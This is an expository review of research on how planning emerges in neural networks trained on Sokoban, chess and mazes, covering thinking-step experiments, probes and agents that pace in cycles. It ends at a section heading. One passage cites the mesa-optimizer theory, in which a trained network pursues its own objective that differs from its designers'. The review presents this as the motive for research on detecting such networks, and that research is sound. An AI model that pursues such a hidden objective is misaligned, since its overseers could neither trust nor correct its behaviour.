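# How planning emerges during training in Sokoban, chess and maze-solving agents

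## The games, the networks and what counts as planning

An artificial agent plans when it chooses its next move by working out what later moves would lead to. Chess programs have done this for decades with search procedures that programmers wrote by hand. More recently, researchers have found signs of planning inside neural networks that contain no such procedure. These networks were trained to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, chess or maze games, and during training they came to represent future moves and use them to choose the next one.

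The Sokoban networks learned by reinforcement learning. An agent plays and collects rewards and penalties, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that moves that led to reward become more likely. The training is model-free, which means programmers don't supply a model of how the game works or a search to run on one. It is far from obvious when planning appears during such training, what it consists of, or whether it grows gradually out of simpler rules or arrives abruptly. Most of the direct evidence about timing comes from Sokoban. The main studies of chess look-ahead, and of most maze agents, examined networks that had already been trained.

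### Sokoban and its levels

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and open floor, with equal numbers of boxes and targets. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The player solves the level when every box is on a target.

The player can push boxes but not pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a straight wall can slide along it but never leave it. One careless push can make a level unsolvable while many moves remain, so a player who always takes the nearest gain will often lose.

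Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used a step penalty of 0.1, ten times as large. The +1 encourages the agent to place a box early, but the agent gets the +10 only if it places all of them, and the step penalty discourages delay.

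Nearly all the Sokoban work uses the public Boxoban collection, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released as *boxoban levels*. Each level is a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is wall, which leaves 8 by 8 squares for play. The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels, 100,000 validation levels and 1,000 test levels. The medium set has 450,000 training levels and 50,000 validation levels, and the hard set has 3,332 levels.

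In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) define "medium" and "hard" levels as those that particular networks failed to solve. To build the medium set, they trained a small recurrent network, wiping its memory at every step, until it solved about 95% of the easy levels. They then generated new levels and kept those that this network failed in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a larger network, with its memory intact, on easy and medium levels together until it solved about 85%, and kept the medium-type levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. The medium levels are a natural place to look for the benefits of planning because they were too difficult for a network with no memory of its earlier computation.

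### The networks

Guez and colleagues also designed the network at the centre of the Sokoban research, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. They wanted an architecture with no built-in planning structure, so they assembled it from standard parts. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every square of the board, and each filter covers only a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. An LSTM is a recurrent layer, which means it carries a memory from step to step. A ConvLSTM combines the two, so its memory is laid out like the board. In DRC(3,3), each of the three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. A layer's memory is like 32 transparent sheets, called channels, laid over the board.

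The "(3,3)" stands for three layers and three ticks. At each environment step, meaning each move in the game, the network encodes the board as an input $i_t$ and then passes through its stack of layers $N = 3$ times before it outputs a move:

$$s_{t,0} = s_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t,n} = f_\theta(i_t, s_{t,n-1}) \ \text{ for } n = 1,\dots,N, \qquad s_t = s_{t,N}.$$

Here $s$ is the memory of all the layers together and $f_\theta$ is one pass through them, with weights $\theta$. With three layers and three ticks, the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence per move. The memory survives from one move to the next, so the network can continue an unfinished computation after the agent acts. To help information travel, the top layer feeds back into the bottom one at the next tick, and each layer receives a summary of its whole grid. At the end the network outputs a policy (a probability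 for each move) and a value (an estimate of the reward still to come).

Two versions of this network recur in the literature, and their training step counts are not comparable. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps on an 8 by 8 symbolic board. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs, which has 1.29 million weights, for 2 billion steps on 10 by 10 colour images.

The chess systems AlphaZero, from DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same idea, combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores possible continuations. The network takes in a position and outputs a policy over legal moves and a value for the position. The search uses both, and during training the network learns from the search results. To study what the network does by itself, researchers switch the search off, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues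 (2024) did with Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a word. It has no ticks, so any look-ahead has to happen within one pass through the network.

The best-known maze agent is a convolutional policy network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese. It takes in a picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for the next move.

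### One position, four ways to choose

The small level below uses Boxoban notation, in which # is a wall, @ is the player, $ is a box and a full stop is a target. It is a simplified version of the "Cutoff" levels that Bush and colleagues built by hand.

```
########
#  #####
#@$. $.#
#  #####
#  #####
########
```

The near box is one square from a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box right onto that target earns a point immediately but makes the level unsolvable, because the box blocks the corridor. The player can no longer get behind the far box, and pushing the near box deeper only jams it against the far one. Pushing the near box up traps it in a corner of the room. The player can solve the level in seventeen moves by first pushing the near box down, out of the way. The player can then enter the corridor, push the far box onto its target, come back, push the near box up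 to its original square, and push it right onto the remaining target.

A heuristic is a rule that picks a move from features of the present position without working out its consequences. "If a box is next to a target and you are behind it, push" is a heuristic that fails here, but better ones would succeed. A network with the two rules "never plug a corridor that has a box in it" and "never push a box into a corner" would be left with the downward push without having worked out anything about the future. A correct move is therefore weak evidence of planning. Jenner and colleagues make the same point about chess, where a network could learn to play knight forks purely from what they look like on the board.

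Look-ahead means using information about future moves to choose the present one. A network is looking ahead if it represents the player's later walk through the corridor entrance and keeps the entrance clear for that reason, even if it never represents the losing sequence of moves.

A plan is a sequence of future actions represented inside the network. In Sokoban the representation is more like a map than a list. Bush and colleagues define two labels for every square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other is the direction in which the next box pushed off it will move. Either label can also be "never". In the level above, a correct plan at the start marks the near box's square "down", the square below it "up" and the far box's square "right". The map is incomplete because each label covers only the next move. The near box will cross its starting square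 a second time, moving right, but that square's label cannot show this until the first push is over.

Search is a stricter criterion, which Taufeeque and colleagues define as generating several possible plans, partial or complete, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. A network that searches would represent the rightward, upward and downward pushes and some of the consequences of each, evaluate two of them as leading to bad outcomes, and choose the third.

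### Where researchers draw the line

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, judging whether an agent plans by what it does rather than by examining its internals. They listed three things a planning agent should do: generalise to new layouts, learn from modest amounts of data, and perform better with extra time to compute. They defended this approach by asking whether a definition should exclude a network for having the wrong mechanism if it imitates a planning procedure almost perfectly. However, a large enough set of heuristics might pass the same tests.

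Bush and colleagues therefore define planning by what happens inside the agent. It must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and those plans must influence what it does. Older definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit model of the environment, which a model-free agent lacks by definition, so Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement and accept any means of predicting consequences. They consider only decision-time planning, which happens while the agent is choosing a move. The blog post *Model-Free Planning*, a plain-language account of the same research, distinguishes this from background planning, in which an agent practises against a model of the world during training to improve its policy.

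Taufeeque and colleagues separate the claim that an agent has a causally represented plan from the stronger claim that it searches. An agent has such a plan if a simple model $m$ can predict its future actions from its present internal state, and if changing that state changes the actions to match. In symbols, $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$, where $z_t$ is the network's present state, $s_k$ is a hypothetical later state of the game and $a_k$ is the action the agent takes there.

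The difference matters for a network that holds one plan at a time and repairs it. Suppose it first marks the near box "right", then detects the blocked corridor and changes the mark to "down". It meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions, because it has formed a plan, evaluated it and acted on the result, but it has not searched by the stricter definition, which requires comparing competing plans. Real cases are close to this boundary. Bush and colleagues describe their agent's procedure as resembling search from both ends of the route, while Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that theirs does no explicit search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found route segments in that network that suppress one another until the strongest survives. Whether this counts as search depends on whether the strength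 of an activation counts as a value, so the dispute is partly about words. In chess, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela's network considers several lines of play, which would be closer to search than looking ahead along a single line.

### Checkpoints, probes and interventions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one point in training. Researchers can study how a network develops by loading its checkpoints and testing each one without further training. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million, so a change that took 200,000 steps would look instantaneous.

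A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while playing. Bush and colleagues' basic probe takes the 32 numbers $g$ stored at one square and computes a score $w_k^\top g$ for each of the five labels, so it has only 160 parameters and little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. As a check, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. They report macro F1, the equally weighted average of each label's F1 score, which balances precision (how many of the probe's positive answers are right) and recall (how many true cases it finds). Plain accuracy would mislead because most squares are labelled "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. Its macro F1 could not exceed 0.2, because it would score zero on the four directions. Probes need retraining at every checkpoint because the labels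 describe what the agent goes on to do, which changes as it learns.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test for use with interventions, in which they change the activations or weights and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues write "down" or "never" at a chosen square by adding the probe's vector for that label to the memory there, $g' = g + w_k$. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a set level. Jenner and colleagues use activation patching. They run the network on a chess position and on a slightly altered copy, then transplant activations from the altered run into the original one, a square at a time. If the network's preference for its original move falls sharply, that square held information that the network used to choose the move.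 Researchers can also ablate a component, which means setting it to zero.

### What "gradual" and "abrupt" could mean

Planning could emerge early or late in training, and gradually or suddenly in either case. How quickly it emerges also depends on which of three things one measures. The first is performance, which is either the share of levels solved or the planning effect, meaning how much that share rises when the agent must first stand still for a few thinking steps. The second is representation, or how well probes can read future moves from the agent's activations. The third is whether the weights contain the connections that build and correct a plan.

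These measures can change at different rates. A level is either solved or not, and the seventeen-move solution above fails if one crucial push is wrong. As a crude model, suppose that a network gets each move right with independent probability $p$ and that no error can be undone. It then solves the level with probability $p^{17}$, which is about 2% at $p = 0.8$ and about 42% at $p = 0.95$. A steady improvement in the plan would therefore look like a sudden jump in the success rate. Conversely, a planning mechanism might form suddenly in the weights while the success rate barely changes, because heuristics already solve most of the levels. Averaging over many levels or several training runs also smooths out jumps that occur in each one.

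This question is interesting largely because of the theory of learned optimisation. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it searches internally for outputs that score well on an objective of its own, which may differ from the one its designers trained it on. Taufeeque and colleagues cite this as their motive in *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), and their long-term aim is to detect such networks. Hubinger and colleagues argue that because training proceeds by small improvements, it can reach such an algorithm only along a path on which performance keeps roughly rising. They suspect that much of the algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. A record of how planning forms in a Sokoban network tests that suspicion on a small scale.

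## How the benefit of extra thinking time changes as a Sokoban agent trains

A chess program with a hand-written search usually plays better when it has more time per move. Guez and colleagues tested whether the same is true of the DRC. They made trained Sokoban agents take up to ten actions that did nothing at the start of each level, then let them play normally. During these actions the board stayed the same, but the network kept running and updating its memory. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, and the success rate rose by about 5 percentage points. A simpler recurrent network, an LSTM whose memory is not laid out like the board, did not improve in this way.

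These agents had no forced pauses during training, so they were never directly rewarded for using one. The benefit must come from computation that the network already carries over from one move to the next.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) repeated the experiment in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the first version of the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues. They trained a DRC(3,3) for 2.003 billion environment steps. It solved 76.6% of 50,000 medium levels with no thinking steps and 81.3% with six, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. They tested up to 16 thinking steps, and no number did better than six.

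Extra thinking time helps on balance, but it also causes some failures. Six thinking steps turned 6.87% of all levels from failures into successes and 2.23% from successes into failures. That is about 29% of the levels the agent failed without thinking and about 3% of those it solved. If the extra steps had only disturbed the network at random, gains and losses should have been about equal. In a further 19% of levels, the agent succeeded either way but earned a higher return after thinking, usually because it found a shorter solution. In another 5%, it succeeded either way but earned a lower return after thinking.

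Very long pauses have erratic effects. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on levels from older puzzle collections, many with larger boards than any it had trained on. It solved one level only with 128 thinking steps, and it solved another with 0 to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more. A conventional search that keeps its best solution so far would not get worse with time, so the second case suggests that the network's memory eventually drifts into states that training did not prepare it for. When Bush and colleagues removed the player from the board, their agent similarly formed a plan in some levels and lost it many steps later.

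### The planning effect at successive checkpoints

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured the planning effect of eight thinking steps at checkpoints throughout training to find out when this ability appears. The effect rises steeply within the first 70 million training steps (3.5% of training) and grows a little more until about 200 million. It then holds steady on hard levels and slowly decays on medium ones for the remaining 1.8 billion steps.

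The agent's ordinary success rate, without thinking steps, follows a different course:

| Environment steps | Unfiltered test levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

At 100 million steps, the agent failed more than half the medium levels but already benefited strongly from extra thinking time. Its solve rate on those levels later rose by almost 29 percentage points, while the benefit from extra thinking time rose slightly and then shrank. Most of what the agent learned in the last 95% of training therefore improved its play without extra thinking time at least as much as its play with it.

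The versions of the paper describe the hard levels differently. In the first, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wrote that the effect "strengthens on the hard levels as training progresses". The main text of the May 2025 version describes it as steady after about 200 million steps, although the plot's caption still says it increases. The two accounts differ on whether training was still improving the agent's use of extra computation a billion steps in, or had largely stopped doing so after a tenth of training. The later main text is more specific and probably more reliable. All versions report the early rise and the decline for medium levels.

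The curve also comes from a single network, which the researchers picked from five training runs, and they reported that their runs were less stable than those of Guez and colleagues. The timing of 70 million steps may therefore not carry over to another run, though the benefit also seems to appear early in one other agent. Bush and colleagues studied an agent with a smaller step penalty and a different view of the board. They gave each checkpoint from the first 50 million steps of training five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels. The benefit emerged during those 50 million steps, at about the point where probes could reliably read the agent's plans.

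### Why the effect might fade on medium levels

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues guess that the benefit declines because the agent's heuristics improve with training, so it needs to think on fewer levels. They add that the agent may also get better at pacing, which means walking in a cycle to gain computing time when a level calls for it. An agent that already paces has less to gain from a pause that an experimenter imposes. The heuristics would still fail on hard levels, so extra thinking time would still help there.

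The planning effect on medium levels may also shrink because the agent fails fewer levels without extra thinking time. The effect is measured in percentage points, so it can't exceed the share of levels that the agent fails without thinking. On medium levels that share fell from 52% at 100 million steps to 23% at the end of training. The final gain of 4.7 points is about a fifth of those failures. If thinking had solved a fifth of the failed levels throughout training, the effect would have fallen from about 10 points at 100 million steps to under 5 at the end, with no change in how the agent thinks. The finished agent still fails 57% of hard levels, which leaves more room for thinking to help. Dividing the planning effect by the failure rate at each checkpoint would show how much of the decline is left for better heuristics to explain. If the effect on hard levels stays constant while the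 agent fails fewer of them, then thinking is solving a growing share of the levels it would otherwise fail.

One could test the guess directly by collecting the medium levels that the agent solves only with extra thinking time at 70 million steps, then checking how later checkpoints solve them without it. If the agent now paces before its first push, it still needs the time and has learned to take it. If it goes straight to the right push, either a heuristic has replaced the planning or the planning has become fast enough to finish before the first move.

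Heuristics and faster planning are hard to tell apart on ordinary levels, since both produce a quick correct answer. Their effects should differ on levels built unlike those in the training set, where heuristics fitted to Boxoban's rooms would be of little use but faster planning should still help. A second approach is to alter the plan inside the network at early and late checkpoints. If the agent has come to rely on heuristics for easier levels, altering the plan should affect its moves on those levels less as training goes on.

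### What the agent does with the time

In levels that the agent solves only when given thinking steps, it places the first three boxes earlier without those steps than with them, and the fourth later. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues interpret this as impatience, in which the agent starts pushing as soon as it finds a route for some of the boxes and so makes the level unsolvable. The fourth box's timing is harder to interpret, because an agent that fails a level has never had all four boxes in place at once.

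In one of these levels, the agent without thinking steps first pushes a box one square to the right. It then goes back for a second box, but by now it can no longer get a third box to its target. It places the two that it still can and then mostly stands still. After six thinking steps, it deals with the second box first and solves the level. In another of the researchers' examples, thinking does mild harm. The agent starts with a box on the far side of the board and wastes moves walking back, but it still solves the level.

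Impatience may be reasonable given the rewards. Waiting six steps loses the agent 0.6 points. The agent trains only on unfiltered levels, and by the end of training it solves 99.3% of comparable test levels. Solving a level instead of failing it is worth at most 26 points: 14 in rewards and up to 12 in step penalties avoided by finishing before the time limit. Even if waiting let the agent solve every level it still fails, the average gain would be less than 0.2 points per level. Waiting before every level would therefore lose more points than it gained, unless it also saved several moves on the levels the agent already solves. An agent that could tell which levels needed extra time would do better, which is why pacing is interesting.

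### Longer corridors need more thinking

Medium levels differ from one another in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what the extra time is for. Bush and colleagues built levels that vary only in corridor length. Each has the same trap as the small level shown earlier, where pushing the near box onto the target at the corridor entrance seals off the box at the far end. They made versions of each level with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, then reflected and rotated them, and report 80 levels of each length.

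The agent needed more thinking steps as the corridor grew:

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels | Extra ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 14 | 3 | 9 |

Bush and colleagues give the second length as 4 in their results, but they almost certainly meant 6, because their description of the levels lists no corridor of length 4.

This pattern is better evidence than the average gain on medium levels, because the researchers predicted it from a particular account of how the agent plans. If the agent works backwards from the far box towards the entrance, it should discover the problem later when the far box is further away. Probes on several of the 14-square levels showed the agent's planned path growing in this direction. Once the path reached the entrance, the agent stopped planning to push the near box onto the target there.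 The agent solved none of the 200 Cutoff levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them.

### Thinking time and the A* search

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly takes the most promising position found so far and generates the positions one move beyond it, which is called expanding a node. The most promising position is the one with the lowest total of moves already made and estimated moves remaining. Here the estimate was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. A* found an optimal solution to each level in anywhere from a few seconds to 15 minutes. The researchers then measured a level's difficulty in two ways, by the length of its optimal solution and by the number of nodes A* expanded to find it.

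They grouped the medium levels by the number of thinking steps at which the network first solved them. Levels that took more thinking had longer optimal solutions on average, but the number of nodes A* searched had only a weak, noisy relationship with thinking time. They attribute this to the network and A* using different heuristics. A* can need to search many nodes on a level where box-to-target distance is a misleading heuristic, and a network with a better heuristic would not have the same difficulty.

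So the DRC does not seem to be running anything much like this version of A*, though it could still search in some other way. The result for solution length is also weaker than it looks. A longer solution offers more chances to go wrong, so an agent that sometimes makes mistakes will fail long levels more often. If each amount of thinking simply gave the agent a fresh attempt, it would fail more of its early attempts at long levels, and those levels would end up in the later groups even if thinking had no special value for long solutions.

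### What else could explain the gain

Guez and colleagues counted this gain as a sign of planning, but Bush and colleagues pointed out that heuristics might produce it too. How plausible that explanation is depends on the heuristic.

One possible explanation is a warm-up effect. The network's memory is blank at the start of a level, but during training it is mostly in the middle of levels, with its memory full. The thinking steps may just let it finish taking in the board. This could account for part of the gain on ordinary levels, but a fixed warm-up should take about as long for a short corridor as for a long one. Another possible explanation is that waiting makes the agent more hesitant to push, which would help on levels where a hasty push makes the puzzle unsolvable. But averaged over all levels, the agent places every box sooner after thinking. It places them later only on levels that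 it fails without the extra thinking but solves with it.

A heuristic that relies on information spreading across the board is much harder to rule out. One example is the rule "never plug a corridor that has a box in it". To apply it, the network has to carry information about a far box to the corridor's entrance, and its small filters pass information only between neighbouring squares. (Each layer also receives a summary of its whole grid, but this doesn't record which corridor a box is in.) A marker meaning "there is an unfinished box down here" could spread a little further along the corridor at every tick. Longer corridors would then need more thinking steps, even though the network would not represent any future moves.

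The thresholds in the corridor experiment imply that a signal travels about four more squares with each extra thinking step. A signal spreading within one layer would cover three squares per step, and one that passed through all three layers at every tick could cover nine. Either a planned path or a simple warning marker could travel at the observed rate. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what the network represents at the corridor entrance and whether changing that representation changes the agent's push.

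A small planning effect is also weak evidence that an agent plans little. Extra time helps only an agent whose computation is unfinished when it makes its first move. A network with no memory cannot use thinking steps, however much it works out in a single pass, and a DRC that completed a perfect plan before its first move would have a planning effect of zero. The decline on medium levels could therefore mean that the agent plans less or that it plans faster.

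## How Sokoban agents learn to pace in order to gain computing time

Pausing before every level isn't worthwhile, but the trained DRC seems to give itself extra computing time on some of them. In one medium level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the agent walks down, up, down, up and down again before it touches a box, and then solves the level. When the researchers make it wait six steps first, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution.

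An agent is pacing when it walks around and returns the game to an earlier state without touching a box. Sokoban always shows the whole board, so the walk can't reveal anything new and changes only the network's memory.

### What a cycle costs

A cycle of four steps loses the agent 0.4 points in step penalties, and solving the level earns a bonus of 10. If nothing else mattered, the cycle would raise the agent's expected score whenever it increased the chance of success by more than 0.4/10, or 4 percentage points.

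Pacing lowers an agent's total reward less than the step penalty suggests, for two reasons. When pacing helps the agent solve a level, the agent also earns a point for the last box and stops incurring step penalties, which would otherwise continue until the time limit (between 91 and 120 steps in training). On a level that it would fail anyway, the episode runs to the time limit whether or not the agent paces, so pacing adds no penalty.

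Discounting makes it more expensive. The training algorithm used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.97$, so each step of delay takes 3% off the value of every later reward. Suppose the agent solves a level with probability $p$ without the cycle and $p'$ with it, and that the solution takes $T = 30$ steps, the median for the training levels. Counting only the bonus $R = 10$ and the penalty $c = 0.1$ for each of the $k = 4$ extra steps, the cycle pays if

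$$p'\,\gamma^{T+k}R \;-\; c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma} \;>\; p\,\gamma^{T}R .$$

For a level that the agent would otherwise solve half the time, the required gain in the chance of success is:

| What counts | No discounting | Discount factor 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus and the cycle's own penalties | 4 points | 17 points |
| Also the last box and the penalties that a solution avoids (time limit of 105 steps) | 1 point | 7 points |

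The delay to the first three boxes' rewards raises the discounted figures by a few more points. If the agent already solves a level 90% of the time, a four-step cycle can't raise its expected discounted return, because even certain success would not make up for the delay.

Both discounted figures are larger than the average gain from forced thinking steps on medium levels, so pacing can be a good policy only on levels where the agent's first plan is likely to fail.

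In their later analysis of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations representing planned routes don't reflect the 0.1 penalty. The network tends to prefer shorter routes because it finishes constructing them sooner. If it trades time against success, it probably does so out of a habit shaped by training rather than by calculating the trade-off on each level.

### Replacing the walk with stillness

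Taufeeque and colleagues ran the finished network on the medium validation levels and found 13,702 cycles after merging those that overlapped. If this count covers all 50,000 levels in the set, the network averaged a little over one cycle for every four levels.

Most cycles start within the first five steps. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports a median start at step 4 and a mean of 8.3, so a minority start much later. The early timing is consistent with the agent gaining time to plan before its first push, but it is weak evidence by itself. The agent usually has to walk to a box before it can push one, so it also has the most opportunity to wander at the start.

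In a more informative test, the researchers forced the agent to stand still for six steps at the start of a level, and about 75% of the cycles in its first five steps of play disappeared. If the agent walked in circles out of fixed habit, it should have kept doing so after the pause. Forced pauses also removed more than 60% of the cycles in DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer and one tick per move. The researchers suspect that more of the smaller network's cycles are accidental.

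They then intervened on individual cycles by holding the agent still for $N$ steps just before it would have begun a cycle of $N$ steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it had made after walking the cycle. Thirty steps is about the length of a whole solution on an ordinary training level, so in most cases pausing led to much the same play as walking the cycle.

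A pause usually, but not always, removes the agent's need for a cycle. After a cycle of $N$ steps, the agent went $N$ further steps without another cycle 98.8% of the time. After a pause of the same length, it did so 82.4% of the time. Without the pause, the figure would have been zero, because the researchers chose moments when a cycle was about to start. Some of the remaining cycles may have nothing to do with computing time, or the network may compute less well when its input stays frozen, which never happened for long in training unless the agent walked into a wall.

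### How good the plan is when a cycle begins

If the agent paces selectively, its plan should be worse than usual when it starts to pace. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with a probe that reads the planned box movements from the network's memory. They scored each plan by how well it matched what the agent then did, and compared the scores with those from the same distribution of timesteps in levels where the agent wasn't in a cycle at that point.

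The plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of cycles and 68% in the comparison group. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, against 0.60 outside them. (A plot in the appendix puts these rates at 1.40 and 0.84, which is a similar ratio.)

The first result is good evidence that the network paces in response to a poor plan. The second is weaker evidence, because a worse plan has more room to improve. A plan that scores 51% is 49 points short of perfect, so a gain of 0.96 points closes about 2% of the gap. A gain of 0.60 points also closes about 2% of the gap for a plan that scores 68%. The figures are therefore consistent with a network that improves its plan at the same proportional rate whether it is pacing or walking somewhere useful. The network could still be pacing to gain time, because pacing would put off an irreversible push while the ordinary computation continues.

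The distributions of plan quality for cycles and ordinary moves also overlap. Many cycles start from plans no worse than those behind ordinary moves, and poor plans often don't lead to a cycle. Plan quality affects how likely the agent is to pace, but it leaves much of the pacing unexplained.

### Leftover habits and changes of mind

Cycles could instead be leftovers of imperfect training. They reduce the agent's reward only slightly, so the training algorithm may not have removed them yet. Some of the agent's behaviour fits this explanation. In one medium-difficulty training level, it swaps two boxes on the same target indefinitely, pushing one off and the other on. This isn't pacing, because the agent is moving boxes, but it shows that some useless repetition remained after 2 billion steps of training.

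Taufeeque and colleagues argue against the leftover explanation by comparing the DRC with a ResNet, a convolutional network without memory, trained for the same number of steps. The ResNet is worse at Sokoban but almost never walks in cycles. They conclude that this much training is enough to remove seriously harmful cycles, and probably moderately harmful ones too.

I find the second half of that conclusion hard to get from the comparison.

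A network without memory, such as the ResNet, computes the same output whenever it returns to the same board, so it would tend to repeat a cycle until time ran out. A cycle can therefore lose the ResNet the whole level, whereas it lowers the DRC's score by a fraction of a point. The comparison shows that training removes cycles that can lose the level, but it is much weaker evidence about whether training removes cycles that carry only a small penalty.

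Another explanation for the pacing is harder to dismiss: the agent may start walking on an unfinished plan, change the plan on the way, and retrace its steps. Taufeeque and colleagues built a small level with two equally good routes to a box. The agent took three steps to the right, went back to where it had started, and took the left-hand route. When they wrote either route into its memory on the first step, it followed that route without the detour.

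Such a cycle gives the network extra computing time, but only as a side effect. It would still pass most of the tests above, because it would happen early, start from a poor plan, and disappear if the agent could finish its plan before moving. Replacing it with a pause of equal length would also often lead to the same later moves. These tests show that cycles tend to occur when computation is unfinished, but they can't show that training favoured cycles because of the time they provide.

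A probing experiment gives some support to this deflationary reading. The researchers trained a linear probe on the network's whole memory to detect whether the agent was in a cycle, and its F1 score was only 31%. Always predicting a cycle would score 12.8%, which implies that about 7% of the steps in the test data belonged to cycles. The researchers concluded that the network doesn't represent whether it is in a cycle. If so, it probably has no separate pacing mode that it switches on and off. But a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, and an agent could learn to delay when its plan is weak without representing that it is delaying.

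### Retraining with a cheaper way to wait

The best way to distinguish between these explanations is to change the penalty for waiting during training. Taufeeque and colleagues gave new networks an additional action that does nothing and trained them for 800 million steps, using three random seeds. They set the penalty for this action at values from 0.05 to 0.1 and kept the penalty for an ordinary step at 0.1.

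An agent that walks in cycles only because it switches plans halfway along a route has little use for an idle action, since it has to walk to make that mistake. An agent that gains from delay should idle when doing so loses less reward than walking. The second prediction held, as idle steps replaced walking in cycles and the total number of steps spent in cycles, including idle steps, stayed about constant.

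This is the strongest evidence that training favours delay for its own sake. The constant total is a little surprising, since a smaller penalty gives agents less reason to avoid waiting. But halving the penalty doesn't halve the loss from waiting if the discount factor stays at 0.97. An agent that expects a discounted return of 4 loses another 0.12 points with each step of delay, so cutting the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the total loss per step only from 0.22 to 0.17. The amount of delay may also depend mostly on how much computation a level needs.

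The solve rate fell from 70% to 60% in this experiment, so giving agents an easier way to wait did not make them better players. Agents also have a reason to idle that is unrelated to thinking. Once a level has become unsolvable, an agent can lose fewer points by standing still, at a penalty of 0.05 per step, until time runs out. Counting idle steps before the first push, on levels that the agent goes on to solve, would therefore give the clearest evidence of whether agents idle to think.

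### When pacing could arise in training

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, analyse the incentive in general terms. In their model, an agent can take "thought actions", which earn no reward and change only the agent's internal state, not the world. They prove that an optimal policy never takes one. An agent that would think for $k$ steps and then act could do better by acting the same way immediately, since thinking only discounts the eventual return by a factor of $\gamma^k$.

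Thinking can still increase the agent's return while its policy is imperfect. Let $v(s,\tau)$ be the return the agent expects under its current policy in world state $s$ and internal state $\tau$. An update that improves this policy with full information will introduce a thought action leading to $\tau'$ only if $\gamma\,v(s,\tau')$ exceeds the value of every ordinary action. The agent must therefore already play better from $\tau'$ than from $\tau$. It stops thinking when the gain from one more step is too small to offset the loss from discounting.

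Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with an agent on a 5 by 5 grid that has to visit one corner and then the opposite one. They first trained it to walk to either corner on a cue, then let it produce the cues itself as thought actions. About 30% of its actions were thoughts at first, and this fell to about 15%, or roughly two per episode, as it learned. By then, it produced one cue, walked to the first corner, produced the other cue and walked to the second.

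The theory suggests that in Sokoban, training can't favour pacing until the network plays better after extra computation. In the DRC, that benefit rises steeply during the first 70 million steps. Pacing should then decline on levels where the agent learns to find the right move at once. It may not disappear, because the policy in the proof can store the best action for every state, while a small network with nine layers of computation per move may never manage that on hard levels.

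The Sokoban case differs from Hanna and Corrado's model in two other ways. They assume that rewards are never negative, since otherwise an agent might think just to put off a loss. Sokoban has negative rewards, although the agent still incurs the step penalty while pacing. The DRC also computes during every move, so it can often think while walking somewhere useful.

None of the studies of this network counts cycles at intermediate checkpoints. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the agent learned to pace during training to get more computing time. The retraining experiment supports the claim that the agent had an incentive to pace, but it doesn't show when the pacing started. In later work, Taufeeque and colleagues examined checkpoints of the original network, but they tracked connections between weights, not the agent's movements.

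Counting cycles wouldn't show when pacing develops either. An untrained agent moves almost at random and constantly retraces its steps, so the count should start high and fall as the agent learns to move purposefully. Repeating the forced pause at each checkpoint would be more useful. Six thinking steps should remove almost none of the cycles caused by random movement, and the share they remove should rise towards 75% as pacing develops.

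## Reading plans from a Sokoban agent's activations at successive checkpoints

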